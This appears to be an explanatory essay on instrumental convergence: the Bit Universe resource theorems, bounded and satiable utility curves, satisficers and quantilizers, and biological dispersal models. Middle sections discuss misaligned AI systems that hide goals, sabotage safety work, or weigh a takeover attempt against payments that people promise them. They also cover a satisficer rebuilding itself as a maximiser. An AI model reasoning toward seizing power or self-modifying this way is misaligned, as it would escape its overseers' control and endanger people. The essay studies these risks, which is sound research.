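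In the third row, Theorem 2 does apply, and every optimal plan takes something from h. But one bit is enough, and the agent has no use for the other three. Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their results by saying that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". But Theorem 2 guarantees only a single non-null action. To show that the agent takes everything in h, they also need to assume that there are enough 0s elsewhere to use it all up.

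They also assume that the agent is indifferent only to region h. Suppose there is another such region, g, also with four bits and a weight of 0. An agent that starts with 0000 at home needs four units of energy and can get them all from g, so its best total without touching h is now 4. It still has to take four bits from somewhere, but the model doesn't require it to take them from h, where people live. The AI with the archive is indifferent to almost the whole universe, so its position is closer to this one than to the original example.

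Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They argue that an agent could take the energy available elsewhere and Earth's too, so one would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields, which they consider implausible. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the agent could take both.

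Their reply works for an agent that can still use more energy after it has taken everything easier to reach. But the model also allows that an agent whose needs end sooner would have no use for Earth's energy. The dispute therefore depends less on how much energy the Solar System contains than on whether the agent's goal can be satisfied.

Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that few real agents would be in the situation described in the last row. An agent in the Bit Universe knows that its bits are 1s, so it never needs to check them. If a stray particle could turn a 1 back into a 0, the agent would have a use for some reserve energy. As in the archive example, this uncertainty gives an otherwise indifferent agent a reason to take more resources. However, uncertainty about the expansion itself can give it a reason not to expand.

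### Assumptions a critic can reject

In the model, the agent's actions in one region affect other regions only through its pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this is not entirely realistic, since physical space has no such boundaries. Suppose an AI has a data hall near a valley it cares nothing about. If mining the valley would fill the hall with dust, the AI would have a reason to leave the valley alone. But if a river in the valley threatened to flood the hall, the AI would have a reason to dam it, even if it needed nothing from the valley. Dropping the assumption that regions are independent therefore makes the agent harder to predict, but does not necessarily mean it would leave more regions alone.

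The proofs of Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 would work for any utility function that ignores the state of region i, whether or not it is additive. Additivity does matter in the Bit Universe, because every additional 1 in a region is worth as much as the first. An agent that wanted three 1s anywhere and didn't care about a fourth would stop taking resources much sooner. A critic who rejects additivity can therefore dispute how much the agent would take, but not whether it would take the resources its best plan requires.

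A more damaging objection is that utility in the model depends only on the final outcome. The model therefore leaves out agents that object to theft itself, even when everything is later returned, and agents that care about keeping their promises along the way. Such agents are possible, and Omohundro always allowed for reasons like theirs against taking resources. But someone would have to build those objections in, and an AI in an unclaimed valley would have nobody to steal from.

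Critics can also deny that acquiring resources yields more than it uses up. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, summarised the paper with the proviso that the resources must be worth more than those used to extract them. The theorems deal with this by assuming that the agent gets back everything it invests. Suppose instead that entering h uses one unit of energy, which the agent never recovers. An agent that starts with 0000 at home can burn one home bit to enter, burn bits in h and change its remaining three home bits, for a total of 3. This still beats the 2 it could reach by staying out. Agents that start with 1100 or 1110 can get 3 either way, so they no longer have a reason to go. An agent that starts with 1111 would have to destroy a 1 to enter, and would do strictly worse than by staying out. A small unrecovered loss can therefore remove the reason to expand when the agent has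 little to gain, but it doesn't deter an agent with enough to gain.

Risk has a similar effect. The agent in the model knows exactly what each action will do, but suppose that entering h takes no resources and has some chance of ruining everything, leaving a total of 0. An agent with 0000 at home should go if that chance is below 50%, since it can expect only 2 by staying. An agent with 1110 should go only if the chance is below 25%, and an agent with 1111 should not go if there is any risk. If the danger comes from inhabitants who might resist, the agent can also compare fighting with cooperating. Shulman argued that an AI also has less motive for conflict when it is less likely to win. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, too, the agent trades as long as trade brings it more than force would.

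But leaving out risk also removes some reasons to expand. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so no disaster can strike it, and the model has no natural way to represent its destruction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their possible workarounds "somewhat ad hoc". The agent also has no need for the backup systems in Bostrom's argument, because nothing in the model breaks. Adding realistic dangers would therefore discourage some agents from expanding and encourage others, depending on whether expanding was more dangerous than staying put.

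Finally, the agent in the model always finds the best plan, which no real system could do in a complicated world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to strip regions of resources. They expect a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates expected-utility maximisation to do so if it could work out how. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether people will build such a system. The paper recommends research on systems that do not maximise a utility function as one of two ways to avoid the problem. The other is to give the system goals that make it treat the regions where people live as people would wish.

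Even a critic who rejects all of these assumptions can hardly deny the narrower claim that an agent has a reason to take resources if its best plan requires more than it has and it can get them without too much effort or risk. This holds whether or not the agent has rivals or evolved ancestors. Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence alone doesn't give an agent this reason, but a goal can.

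How often real goals meet the condition is a separate question. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a computer science doctoral student's explanation of the paper, initially described instrumental convergence as proven within the toy model. A reader objected that the thesis can't be proven because it is not a mathematical fact. In the reader's view, one can only build toy models in which something like it happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how closely the model resembles reality. The reader expected the result to hold in many such models. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much this and later theorems reveal about the danger from actual AI systems.

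Benson-Tilsen and Soares chose a utility function for the Bit Universe that gives the agent a use for spare bits whenever there are 0s elsewhere that it wants to turn into 1s. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices they would tend to favour.

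## The view that it depends on whether the goal can be satisfied

In the Bit Universe, two agents had the same goal, but the one that started with only 0s at home had a use for everything in the neighbouring region, while the one that started with only 1s had a use for none of it. Some writers conclude from cases like these that an agent without rivals or evolved instincts can have a reason to expand, but does not always have one. They think an agent's demand for resources depends on how quickly further resources lose their value to it, and on whether that value ever reaches zero.

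### Four utility curves

Let r be the amount of resources an agent controls, counted in units such as a data hall with its own power supply. A utility curve u(r) shows how much the agent values having r units. Its shape depends on the agent's final goal and on what resources can do for that goal. An AI that values every paperclip equally has a linear utility curve only if each additional tonne of steel yields the same number of paperclips.

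It makes sense to compare the risks two agents would accept, but not to compare their utility numbers directly, because the scale of those numbers is arbitrary. Doubling all of an agent's numbers would not change any of its choices. Suppose an agent has ten units and is considering an expansion that would raise its total to R if it succeeded and leave it with nothing if it failed. If p is the chance of failure, the agent goes ahead when (1 − p) × u(R) is greater than u(10), so the highest risk it will accept is 1 − u(10)/u(R).

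| Curve | u(r) | Ceiling | Highest acceptable risk to reach 20 units | Highest acceptable risk to reach a million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | None | 50% | 99.999% |
| Logarithmic | log₂(1 + r) | None | 21% | 83% |
| Bounded but always rising | 1 − 2⁻ʳ | 1, never reached | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| Flat beyond a threshold | r/10 up to ten units, then 1 | 1, reached at ten units | 0 | 0 |

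The linear agent will risk almost everything for a large enough prize. The logarithmic agent is more careful, because each further unit adds less utility than the last. But its utility has no ceiling, so for any risk short of certain failure, some prize would be large enough for it to accept. To accept a 99% risk of losing its ten units, it would need a prize of about 10¹⁰⁴ units, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An insatiable agent may therefore turn down some gambles because no real prize is large enough, but it would always take extra resources that came without risk.

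### Why a ceiling does not mean "enough"

The third curve approaches 1 but never reaches it. Each unit halves the remaining gap, so after r units the gap is 2⁻ʳ. After ten units it is 1/1024, so everything the agent could still gain, including the rest of the universe, is worth less than a thousandth of what it has. The agent therefore refuses any expansion with more than about a 0.1% chance of total loss. After twenty units, the highest chance it accepts is below one in a million.

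This agent is still insatiable because every unit adds some utility, even though the eleventh adds only about 0.0005 and the hundredth far less. It would accept free resources for as long as someone offered them, whereas the agent with the flat curve would be indifferent to more once it had ten units. A bound on utility therefore limits the risk an agent will take to get more, but doesn't remove its reason to want more unless the utility is also satiable.

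The AI with the archive has a curve of the third kind. With n new halls and no accidents, its chance of success is 1 − 0.02 × 4⁻ⁿ, which keeps rising but never reaches 1, so it stopped after two halls only because of the risk of an accident. Any all-or-nothing goal is insatiable in this way if more resources always make success slightly more likely but never certain.

Whether an agent expands also depends on how much it would lose if the expansion failed. Suppose an agent with the third curve has ten units and can send out a probe that uses one unit and returns five if it succeeds. If the probe fails, the agent still has nine. Losing one unit would lower its utility by 1/1024, and a successful probe would raise it by 15/16 of that amount, so the agent sends the probe if the chance of success is above about 52%. A linear agent would send it at anything above 20%, and an agent already at the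 threshold of the flat curve would never send it.

For the agent with the third curve, the 52% figure is the same whether it has ten units or a thousand. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that an agent's attitude to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how much it already has. The general formula is 1 − e^(−αr), where a larger α means more caution, and the third curve has α = ln 2, about 0.69. Such an agent avoids staking everything, but it could still expand across a galaxy by sending a long series of probes that mostly succeed.

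### Goals limited in scale or in manner

A goal may also require few resources because it concerns only one place or a short time. If an AI's goal expires in ten years, it can't fetch anything from more than five light-years away, because even light would take longer than that to get there and back. The only other star system within that distance is Alpha Centauri. In practice the AI's reach would be much smaller, since a factory or spacecraft would have to yield more resources than it used before the deadline. An AI that only had to keep the archive readable until tonight would probably not start building either.

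Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, separates the scale of an agent's goals from its other abilities. He describes agency in terms of six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), scale, coherence and flexibility. On this account, a system could be an excellent planner and still care only about what happens nearby and soon. The argument that AI systems might take control of humanity's future therefore depends on a premise about scale. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of Ngo's report, quotes his premise that the AIs will be "autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals".

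A goal's scale does not determine whether it can be fully satisfied. An AI that wanted to put one marker on each planet of the Solar System would have a large-scale goal but need only eight markers. An AI that wanted to weigh a single stone ever more precisely would have a small-scale goal but could always use a better instrument. A lone agent is most likely to keep expanding if its goal is both large in scale and impossible to satisfy fully.

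Developers have reasons to build systems with large-scale goals. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), expect people to ask AI systems to make scientific discoveries and run businesses, which seems to require caring about more than the immediate future. A company could still divide a long project into short tasks and give each one to a system that cares only about that task. This would work better for proofreading than for jobs in which decisions matter mainly for their effects years later.

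Other goals concern how an agent does a task. An AI might want to follow its instructions, keep its promises and stay off land it has no permission to use. Such an AI might leave the empty valley alone even if a data hall there would make the archive safer. The resources this kind of goal requires depend on whether it covers only the agent's own conduct or everyone's. An AI can keep its own promises with very few resources, but one that wants everyone to keep their promises has a much larger task and might find it useful to monitor every conversation on Earth.

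LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a more direct case, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. This goal would limit the AI's growth, but on its own it would give the AI no reason to do any work. A designer would have to combine it with a task and decide how to weigh success at the task against resource use. If the AI with the archive lost 0.01 of utility for each new hall, it would build the first, which adds about 0.014 to its expected utility before the penalty, but not the second, which adds less than 0.003.

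### Preferences that a small share could satisfy

An agent can be easy to coexist with even if it would always gain a little from more resources. Its preferences are *resource-satiable*, in the loose sense that matters here, if a small share of the available resources would satisfy them almost completely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied a similar idea to human values, arguing that the resources within humanity's reach are so vast that there is plenty to go around, even if people waste some of them or accept unnecessary constraints. This is more persuasive for someone who wants a long and happy life than for a utilitarian who values each additional happy life as much as the last, and who would therefore count every unused galaxy as a loss.

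Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use this difference to look for a compromise. They imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds whose interests are stronger than any human's, and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would lose only about 0.01% of the best possible outcome. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that ordinary humans might find this division at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because even a tiny share would make them astronomically rich. The compromise works because total welfare rises almost in proportion to the super-beneficiaries' resources, while ordinary humans gain little from resources beyond a small share.

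The plausibility of the 90% figure depends on the human curve. On the third curve, four units already give about 94% of the maximum. On a logarithmic curve that assigns zero to a single unit, a 0.01% share of 10ⁿ units gives 1 − 4/n of the value of the whole, which reaches 90% only if there are at least 10⁴⁰ units. The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* adds that Bostrom himself once wondered whether future people might invent new and very resource-intensive ways of living well. If they did, a preference that had seemed easy to satisfy would require far more resources, even though what people ultimately wanted had not changed. The same could happen to an AI that discovered a new use for computing power.

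### Agreements with an AI that wants little

Recent work applies these ideas to *misaligned* AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. If being given a modest amount of resources would satisfy such a system, it might prefer an agreement to a risky attempt to seize power. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011), Shulman argued that nearly all utility functions make an agent risk-averse about resources, so that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. He expected such an agent to accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning a conflict. He also suggested that designers could make agents more risk-averse.

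Forethought develops this suggestion with the third kind of curve. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems to behave roughly as if their utility were 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is their wealth in dollars. They imagine an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of receiving the payment people have promised it. Failure, or a broken promise, would leave it with nothing. Taking over is worth at most 0.5, while a promised payment of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or just over 0.5, so the AI prefers the payment. An AI with the same beliefs but linear utility would have to be promised about 98% of the universe.

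That $394 is the present value of a stream of payments, about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. A much less cautious AI, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, would require about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think this could still be a good bargain for the work of a superintelligence. They also warn that an extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

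The proposal depends on the ceiling, because with a logarithmic curve a large enough prize would outweigh any payment, however much the AI trusted people and however unlikely its rebellion was to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill grant that a system that didn't care about acquiring resources would plausibly be better, but they think it might be extremely hard to train one, partly because many training tasks reward systems for obtaining resources. They therefore aim for the third curve rather than the fourth, and their AI would still take whatever resources it could get safely.

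It is also uncertain whether training would produce this curve. Developers can afford to train a system only on small gambles, and its caution would then have to carry over to a chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes and then tested it at astronomically high ones. Forethought says the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly, and acknowledges that the test gambles are still very different from a real chance at world domination. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter worried that a system trained to avoid risk might become too wary to make agreements at all.

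Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers AI systems that hide their real goals and sabotage safety work, but are too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It lists several reasons such a system might not need all available resources. The system might care about its own well-being, or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. It might also want paperclips, but not value a galaxy full of them much more than a warehouse full.

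They point out that even a system with a linear curve might accept an offer. If it has a 1% chance of winning everything and a 51% chance of receiving what people promise, then by the same arithmetic as before it should accept anything above about 2% of the universe. That is a huge amount, but far less than 98%. As the system grows stronger, the share it requires rises in proportion to its chance of winning. With a bounded curve, that share can stay small for much longer, until the system is nearly as confident of winning as it is that people will keep their promise.

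Alex Mallen's 2026 essay for Redwood Research proposes directly satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. He compares them to hunger, which is not a noble motive but doesn't stop someone from being a good person if they can eat without stealing. In his example, an AI wants only a reward of 1 at the end of each task and would not trade it for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0. If the developers reliably give it the reward, it has a reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep giving it the reward. If it is 95% confident, the threshold is about 94%.

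Two preferences can sound alike but differ greatly in how much it takes to satisfy them. An AI that wants a high score from a grader for its own sake is easy to satisfy, since the developers can give it the score without changing the model they use. If it wants high scores because they would shape later models and bring it long-term power, no score will be enough. Mallen therefore suggests finding out what a system wants by offering it real choices, and he thinks learning its preferences accurately is probably the biggest obstacle. A system may also have a second, more ambitious goal that it doesn't reveal, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that one insatiable preference makes the whole set of preferences insatiable.

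These agreements also require the AI to believe people's promises to it. Forethought cites Lukas Finnveden's work on honesty policies, under which an AI company would commit to being truthful with its systems in specified circumstances. Such policies would make a given payment worth more to the AI without changing what it wants.

All of these calculations assume that people are present who can pay the AI and might defeat it. A lone AI would have nobody to bargain with. But the utility curve that makes an AI prefer $394 to an even chance at the universe would also make a lone AI reluctant to stake everything on a dangerous expansion. It would be choosing between keeping what it already has and risking an accident, instead of between accepting a payment and risking a failed rebellion.

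### Designs meant to stop at enough

Unlike the proposals so far, which change what an agent wants, another approach changes how it chooses. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer in charge of the archive might accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Its present equipment gives only 98%, but one new hall would be enough to reach 99%.

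However, a plan to cover the continent with data halls might also have at least a 99% chance of success. The satisficer's rule only requires a plan to be good enough, so it gives no reason to prefer the smaller plan. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. If it starts with small changes, it will probably build one hall, but if it draws plans at random from all that pass, it might do almost anything.

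Stuart Armstrong made a sharper version of this objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He imagined an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips and which is content with an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to keep counting them, as Bostrom's maximiser did with its 32. But if the AI can modify itself or build another AI, it has an easy way to reach its target. For a utility function U, Armstrong argued that in general:

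E[U, if there is an agent maximising U] ≥ E[U, if there is an agent satisficing U]

A satisficer with a target of at least ten expected paperclips would probably meet it by turning into a maximiser, since a competent maximiser should produce at least as many paperclips as a satisficer. The satisficer has no reason to avoid this, because its goal doesn't penalise exceeding the target or anything the maximiser would do afterwards. The result could be an agent that expands without limit, although the original design was meant to stop at ten paperclips.

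Armstrong's title overstates his argument. A satisficer that has already met its target has no need to modify itself, and one that hasn't may find a simpler solution first. His argument does show that satisficing alone doesn't rule out unlimited expansion. A designer could add a preference for plans that use fewer resources, but then that preference, rather than satisficing, would limit the AI's expansion, and the designer would have to define "using fewer resources" to cover anything the AI built or set in motion.

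Jessica Taylor proposed a different design in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as the probability that a human in the same job would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

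Suppose a human engineer looking after the archive would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One of them covers the continent with data halls and has the highest expected utility. The engineer would choose it 0.1% of the time, and a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the continental plan 1% of the time. It will usually do better than the engineer without doing anything the engineer would never do.

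Taylor's design provably makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. On average, the quantilizer's actions therefore cause at most 1/q times as much harm as the engineer's would, even if nobody has worked out in advance which actions are harmful. This also limits the problem Armstrong raised. If the engineer had a one-in-a-million chance of building an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 10% would have at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

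The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If human engineers habitually built more than they needed, a quantilizer that imitated them might do so too. Reducing q makes the system more effective but less safe, and at q = 0.1% the quantilizer in the example always chooses the continental plan, just as a maximiser would. Repeated decisions add to the risk. Over 100 independent choices like this one, the engineer has about a 10% chance of choosing the continental plan at least once, and the quantilizer with q = 10% has about a 63% chance. Quantilization also doesn't define how much is enough, so someone still has to decide when to stop asking for plans.

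## Dispersal among rivals in plants and animals

Zador, LeCun and Pinker trace the urge to expand to natural selection among competitors. Their claim is partly about plants and animals, and biologists have worked out in some detail when selection favours *dispersal*, in which the young leave their birthplace and try to breed elsewhere.

Dispersal seems riskier than staying put. A site where a parent has bred successfully can support life, while a seed carried by the wind may land in a lake. Dispersal also takes time and energy, kills some organisms on the way, and can leave the survivors with genes better suited to their old surroundings than to their new ones (Novak 2014, *Habitat heterogeneities versus spatial type frequency variances*). Yet organisms have evolved wings, rafting behaviour and seeds built to travel, which *Habitat selection during dispersal reduces the energetic cost of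 transport* cites as signs of how demanding these journeys are. *Risky movements?* found no drop in survival among the dispersing young of one large herbivore, but many species disperse even though a large share of the travellers die.

Hamilton and May (1977), in *Dispersal in stable habitats*, showed with a short mathematical argument that costly dispersal can persist even where conditions never change. Taylor (1988), in *An Inclusive Fitness Model for Dispersal of Offspring*, illustrated why this is puzzling with a case in which half of every brood leaves home and half of those die before they find anywhere to breed. The survivors then face competition as stiff as they would have met at home, so one would expect selection to eliminate such behaviour.

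### One adult per site

Hamilton and May imagined a very large number of sites, each with room for one adult. Every adult produces many offspring without a mate and then dies. A fraction d of the offspring leaves, and a fraction s of those survives the journey and lands at random sites. The offspring that stayed at a site then compete with the newcomers for its single place, and each offspring has the same chance of winning.

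The aim is to find an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which is one that no rare alternative can displace by natural selection once it is common. So suppose that everyone sends out a fraction d, except for one mutant parent that sends out a fraction x. The mutant's fitness W(x) is the number of sites that its offspring can expect to win:

W(x) = (1 − x)/(1 − x + sd) + sx/(1 − d + sd)

The first term is the chance of keeping the home site. For each offspring that a parent produces, the mutant leaves 1 − x competitors at home, and sd strangers arrive. The second term counts the sites its offspring win elsewhere. A fraction sx of the mutant's offspring survives the journey, and each survivor faces the usual 1 − d + sd competitors. If x equals d, the terms add up to 1, so a parent that behaves like everyone else replaces itself.

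The next step is to see how fitness changes as the mutant sends out slightly more:

W′(x) = −sd/(1 − x + sd)² + s/(1 − d + sd)

At a stable strategy, a mutant gains nothing by sending out slightly more or slightly fewer than everyone else. Setting x = d and W′ = 0 gives 1 − d + sd = d, and therefore

d = 1/(2 − s)

This is a maximum because the slope of W falls steadily as x rises. Once the whole population sends out this fraction, a parent that sends out any other fraction leaves less than one successor on average.

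| Survivors of the journey (s) | Offspring that leave (d) | All offspring that die on the way | Successors of a parent that sends out none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 9% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 53% | 47% | 0.95 |

More than half of the offspring leave even when nine in ten of those that leave die. The last column shows the competitive pressure in this model. When half of those that leave survive, a family that keeps all its young at home loses a quarter of its sites each generation to families that send some away.

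### Competition among siblings

In a population where no offspring leave (d = 0), no strangers arrive at a parent's site, so one of the parent's own offspring will win it whether ten compete or a hundred. Additional offspring at home only compete with their siblings, and a parent loses nothing by sending them away. The formula therefore reduces to W(x) = 1 + sx for any parent that keeps at least some offspring at home. Even if only 10% of travellers survive, a mutant that sends out half of its brood can expect 1.05 successors, and its descendants increase by about 5% per generation while they are rare.

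As dispersal becomes common, strangers arrive everywhere, and offspring that stay become useful for defending the home site. The stable fraction of offspring that disperse is therefore below 100% unless the journey is completely safe.

The underlying pressure is *kin competition*, in which relatives compete for the same place or resource. Taylor showed that one can treat leaving as an altruistic act. The traveller gives up a fraction c = 1 − s of its chance to breed and frees a place at home. Selection favours more leaving as long as Rk is greater than c, where k is the probability that a home-born individual wins that place and R measures how closely related the home-born individuals are. In Hamilton and May's model R is 1, so dispersal increases until k falls to c. With 10% survival, that happens when strangers win one home site in ten.

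The rule that more than half should leave depends heavily on R. Steven Frank's *Demography and Kin Selection* (1998) gives the stable fraction for any degree of relatedness r among those who compete at home:

d = (r − c)/(r − c²) when c is less than r, and d = 0 otherwise

For clones r is 1, and the formula gives Hamilton and May's result. r is also 1 when the mother controls dispersal, as a plant does by growing wings on its seeds, because she is equally related to all her young. But if the young control their own dispersal and are full siblings of unrelated parents, r is ½. Selection then favours no dispersal if half or more of the travellers die, because each offspring is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Selection on mothers therefore favours sending out more young than selection on the young themselves would.

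Kin competition can favour dormancy instead of movement, because a seed can also avoid competing with its siblings by waiting. Twyman and Gardner (2023), in *Kin selection of time travel*, applied the same reasoning to dormancy, such as that of seeds that lie in the soil for years before they sprout. In their model, a dormant individual dies with probability c and otherwise wakes in some later generation. The stable fraction that goes dormant is 1/(1 + c) if dormant individuals wait long enough never to meet their relatives, almost no individuals move between patches, and each patch has one parent. This is Hamilton and May's formula, 1/(2 − s), where s is the chance of survival, 1 − c.

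### Many rivals, few relatives

In the original model, everyone at home is a sibling. If a patch has room for several adults, a young animal that stays competes partly with strangers' offspring, and leaving does less for its own family. Taylor worked out the stable fraction for patches with n adults, and Parvinen, Ohtsuki and Wakano (2020), in *Evolution of dispersal in a spatially heterogeneous population with finite patch sizes*, give an equivalent formula:

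d = [1 + 2nc − √(1 + 4n(n − 1)c²)] / [2nc(1 + c)]

| Adults per patch | 90% survive the journey | 50% survive | 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 82% | 42% | 27% |
| 10 | 39% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |

With 100 adults per patch, hardly any individuals leave, even when the journey is fairly safe. They face far more rivals at home than they would in a patch with one adult, but very few of those rivals are close relatives.

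Kisdi (2016), in *Dispersal polymorphism in stable habitats*, modelled an extreme case with two kinds of habitat in one landscape. A fraction p of the breeding sites stand alone, as in Hamilton and May's model. The rest form a single large patch where all the young compete equally for all the sites. An individual born there has so many competitors that its departure makes no measurable difference to its siblings. If it stays, it competes with strangers for a site, and if it leaves, it risks dying on the way to equally crowded competition elsewhere. Selection in the large patch therefore works against dispersal whenever the journey kills some of those who leave.

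Which pressure is stronger depends on the share of sites that are solitary. If half the travellers survive and 85% of sites are solitary, the stable fraction of young that disperse is about 58%, not far below the 67% in Hamilton and May's model. If only 30% are solitary, dispersal declines towards zero as long as all individuals follow the same strategy. In between, the population can split into two types that coexist in the same landscape under the same mortality. With 65% solitary sites, Kisdi's formulas imply that one type eventually stops dispersing and holds about 61% of the large patch, while the other disperses about 62% of its young and holds all the solitary sites.

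This complicates the claim that competition produces expansion. In the large patch, unrelated rivals are everywhere, yet the lineage that stays put increases relative to the one that sends its young away, so the presence of rivals is not enough to make a risky journey worthwhile. In Hamilton and May's model, the journey is worthwhile because extra offspring add almost nothing to the lineage at home, where they compete with one another, but have some chance of taking a stranger's site elsewhere.

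In Kisdi's result, the lineage that never leaves a large patch still competes for every site within it, and would fill the whole patch if it could. Selection has removed only its tendency to make risky journeys to places no better than those nearby.

### Better and worse places

Differences in quality between places select against dispersal if they are permanent and organisms can't choose where they land. Biologists usually credit this result to Hastings (1983), in *Can spatial variation alone lead to selection for dispersal?*. Novak explains that good places hold more individuals, so most of those that leave are leaving somewhere good.

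Suppose a meadow has room for 900 adults and a stony slope has room for 100, and both are full. A tenth of each population leaves, and each traveller is equally likely to land in either place. The meadow loses 90 and the slope loses 10, but each receives 50, so the meadow ends up 40 below capacity and the slope 40 above. Even though none died on the way, the average traveller is worse off, because it probably left the meadow, which now has room to spare, and may have landed on the overcrowded slope.

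Liang and Johnstone (2026), in *Evolution of plastic dispersal in stable environment*, give a general argument that selection reduces dispersal on average if kin competition is ignored. In that case, selection favors leaving a patch only when more individuals arrive there than depart. Because some individuals die after departing and never arrive anywhere, departures outnumber arrivals across the whole landscape.

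Parvinen and colleagues combined this effect with kin competition. Two terms in their equation for the direction of selection count against dispersal: the death rate of travellers, and the variance between patches in how many young they produce relative to the number of immigrants they attract. Kin competition favours dispersal and never disappears as long as patches are finite, so dispersal in their model never evolves to zero. However, permanent differences between patches can push it far below the level in a uniform landscape.

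There are exceptions. Hastings himself pointed out that some dispersal can survive if organisms adjust it to their circumstances, for example by leaving only when their home is crowded. *The evolution of dispersal in spatially varying environments* (2001) gives an example in which costly dispersal is stable because individuals can move more than once. Liang and Johnstone show that accidental dispersal can also lead selection to favour more dispersal. In their example, two islands have 500 adults each, and each adult has 10 offspring on the poor island and 50 on the rich one. At least a fifth of the young on both islands drift away whatever selection favours. If half of all travellers die, the stable outcome is for half of the poor island's young to leave, because so many arrivals from the rich island crowd them. Places that vary from year to year, unlike the meadow and the slope, can also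 favour spreading even without rivals.

### One owner for every site

Hamilton and May remarked that the stable strategy in their model is "suboptimal for the population as a whole". When every parent sends out the stable fraction of its offspring, each still leaves one successor on average, as it would if none dispersed, and every site is full either way. But if 10% of dispersing offspring survive the journey, 47 of every 100 offspring die on the way. A family that stopped dispersing while the others continued would leave fewer successors.

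If a single owner held all the sites and wanted only to keep them occupied, it would have no need to send offspring elsewhere, because each site already produces more than enough to fill itself. With very large broods, the owner would be indifferent to dispersal, because some offspring would always stay and keep the sites full. If it placed any value on the lost offspring, or if broods were smaller, it would prefer to send none. If each parent has three offspring, each offspring leaves with probability one half, and one traveller in ten survives, about 11% of the sites will be empty in the next generation, compared with none if all the offspring stay.

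The single owner therefore sends out none, while competing families send out a fraction 1/(2 − s), which is always more than half. In this model, competition between families accounts for all of the dispersal. In Liang and Johnstone's version of the calculation, the advantage of leaving is the benefit to the relatives a traveller leaves behind minus the harm to any relatives it displaces where it lands. If everyone belongs to the same lineage, any site a traveller wins is one its lineage already held, so the advantage cancels out.

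Frank describes a similar contrast for taking resources. Members of a group share a common pool, and each does better relative to the others by taking more, but greedier groups produce less. If z is the average level of greed, from 0 to 1, the average member's success is 1 − z. The stable level is z = 1 − r, where r is the relatedness within the group. Groups of strangers therefore ruin the pool, members related by ¼ settle at a greed of 0.75 and get a quarter of what they could have had, and clones do not overexploit the pool. Relatedness thus makes members take less from a shared pool, but it increases dispersal when the competitors at home are siblings and those elsewhere are strangers, while a single owner has no reason either to grab resources or to disperse.

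These comparisons support Zador and LeCun on one point, that competition can drive a lineage to spread despite heavy losses where a lone owner of the same land would stay put. But the owner in this example is assumed to have a goal that can be satisfied, and Hamilton and May's model contains no unclaimed land. It therefore can't show what that owner, or one that wanted ever more offspring, would do with empty land nearby.

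Individuals can also disperse less than would maximize their group's total offspring. In *Inertia*, Delgado, Ratikainen and Kokko (2011) attribute the excess dispersal in Hamilton and May's model to the fact that no site in it is ever emptied by an outside disaster. In their simple example, two siblings are born in a patch with room for one breeder, and a second patch is empty. A breeder has three offspring. If a sibling that leaves has an 80% chance of dying, its expected payoff from leaving is 1.35, counting the benefit to its relative at half weight, compared with 1.5 from staying. So both stay, and the pair produces three offspring. The pair would have produced 3.6 on average if one had left.

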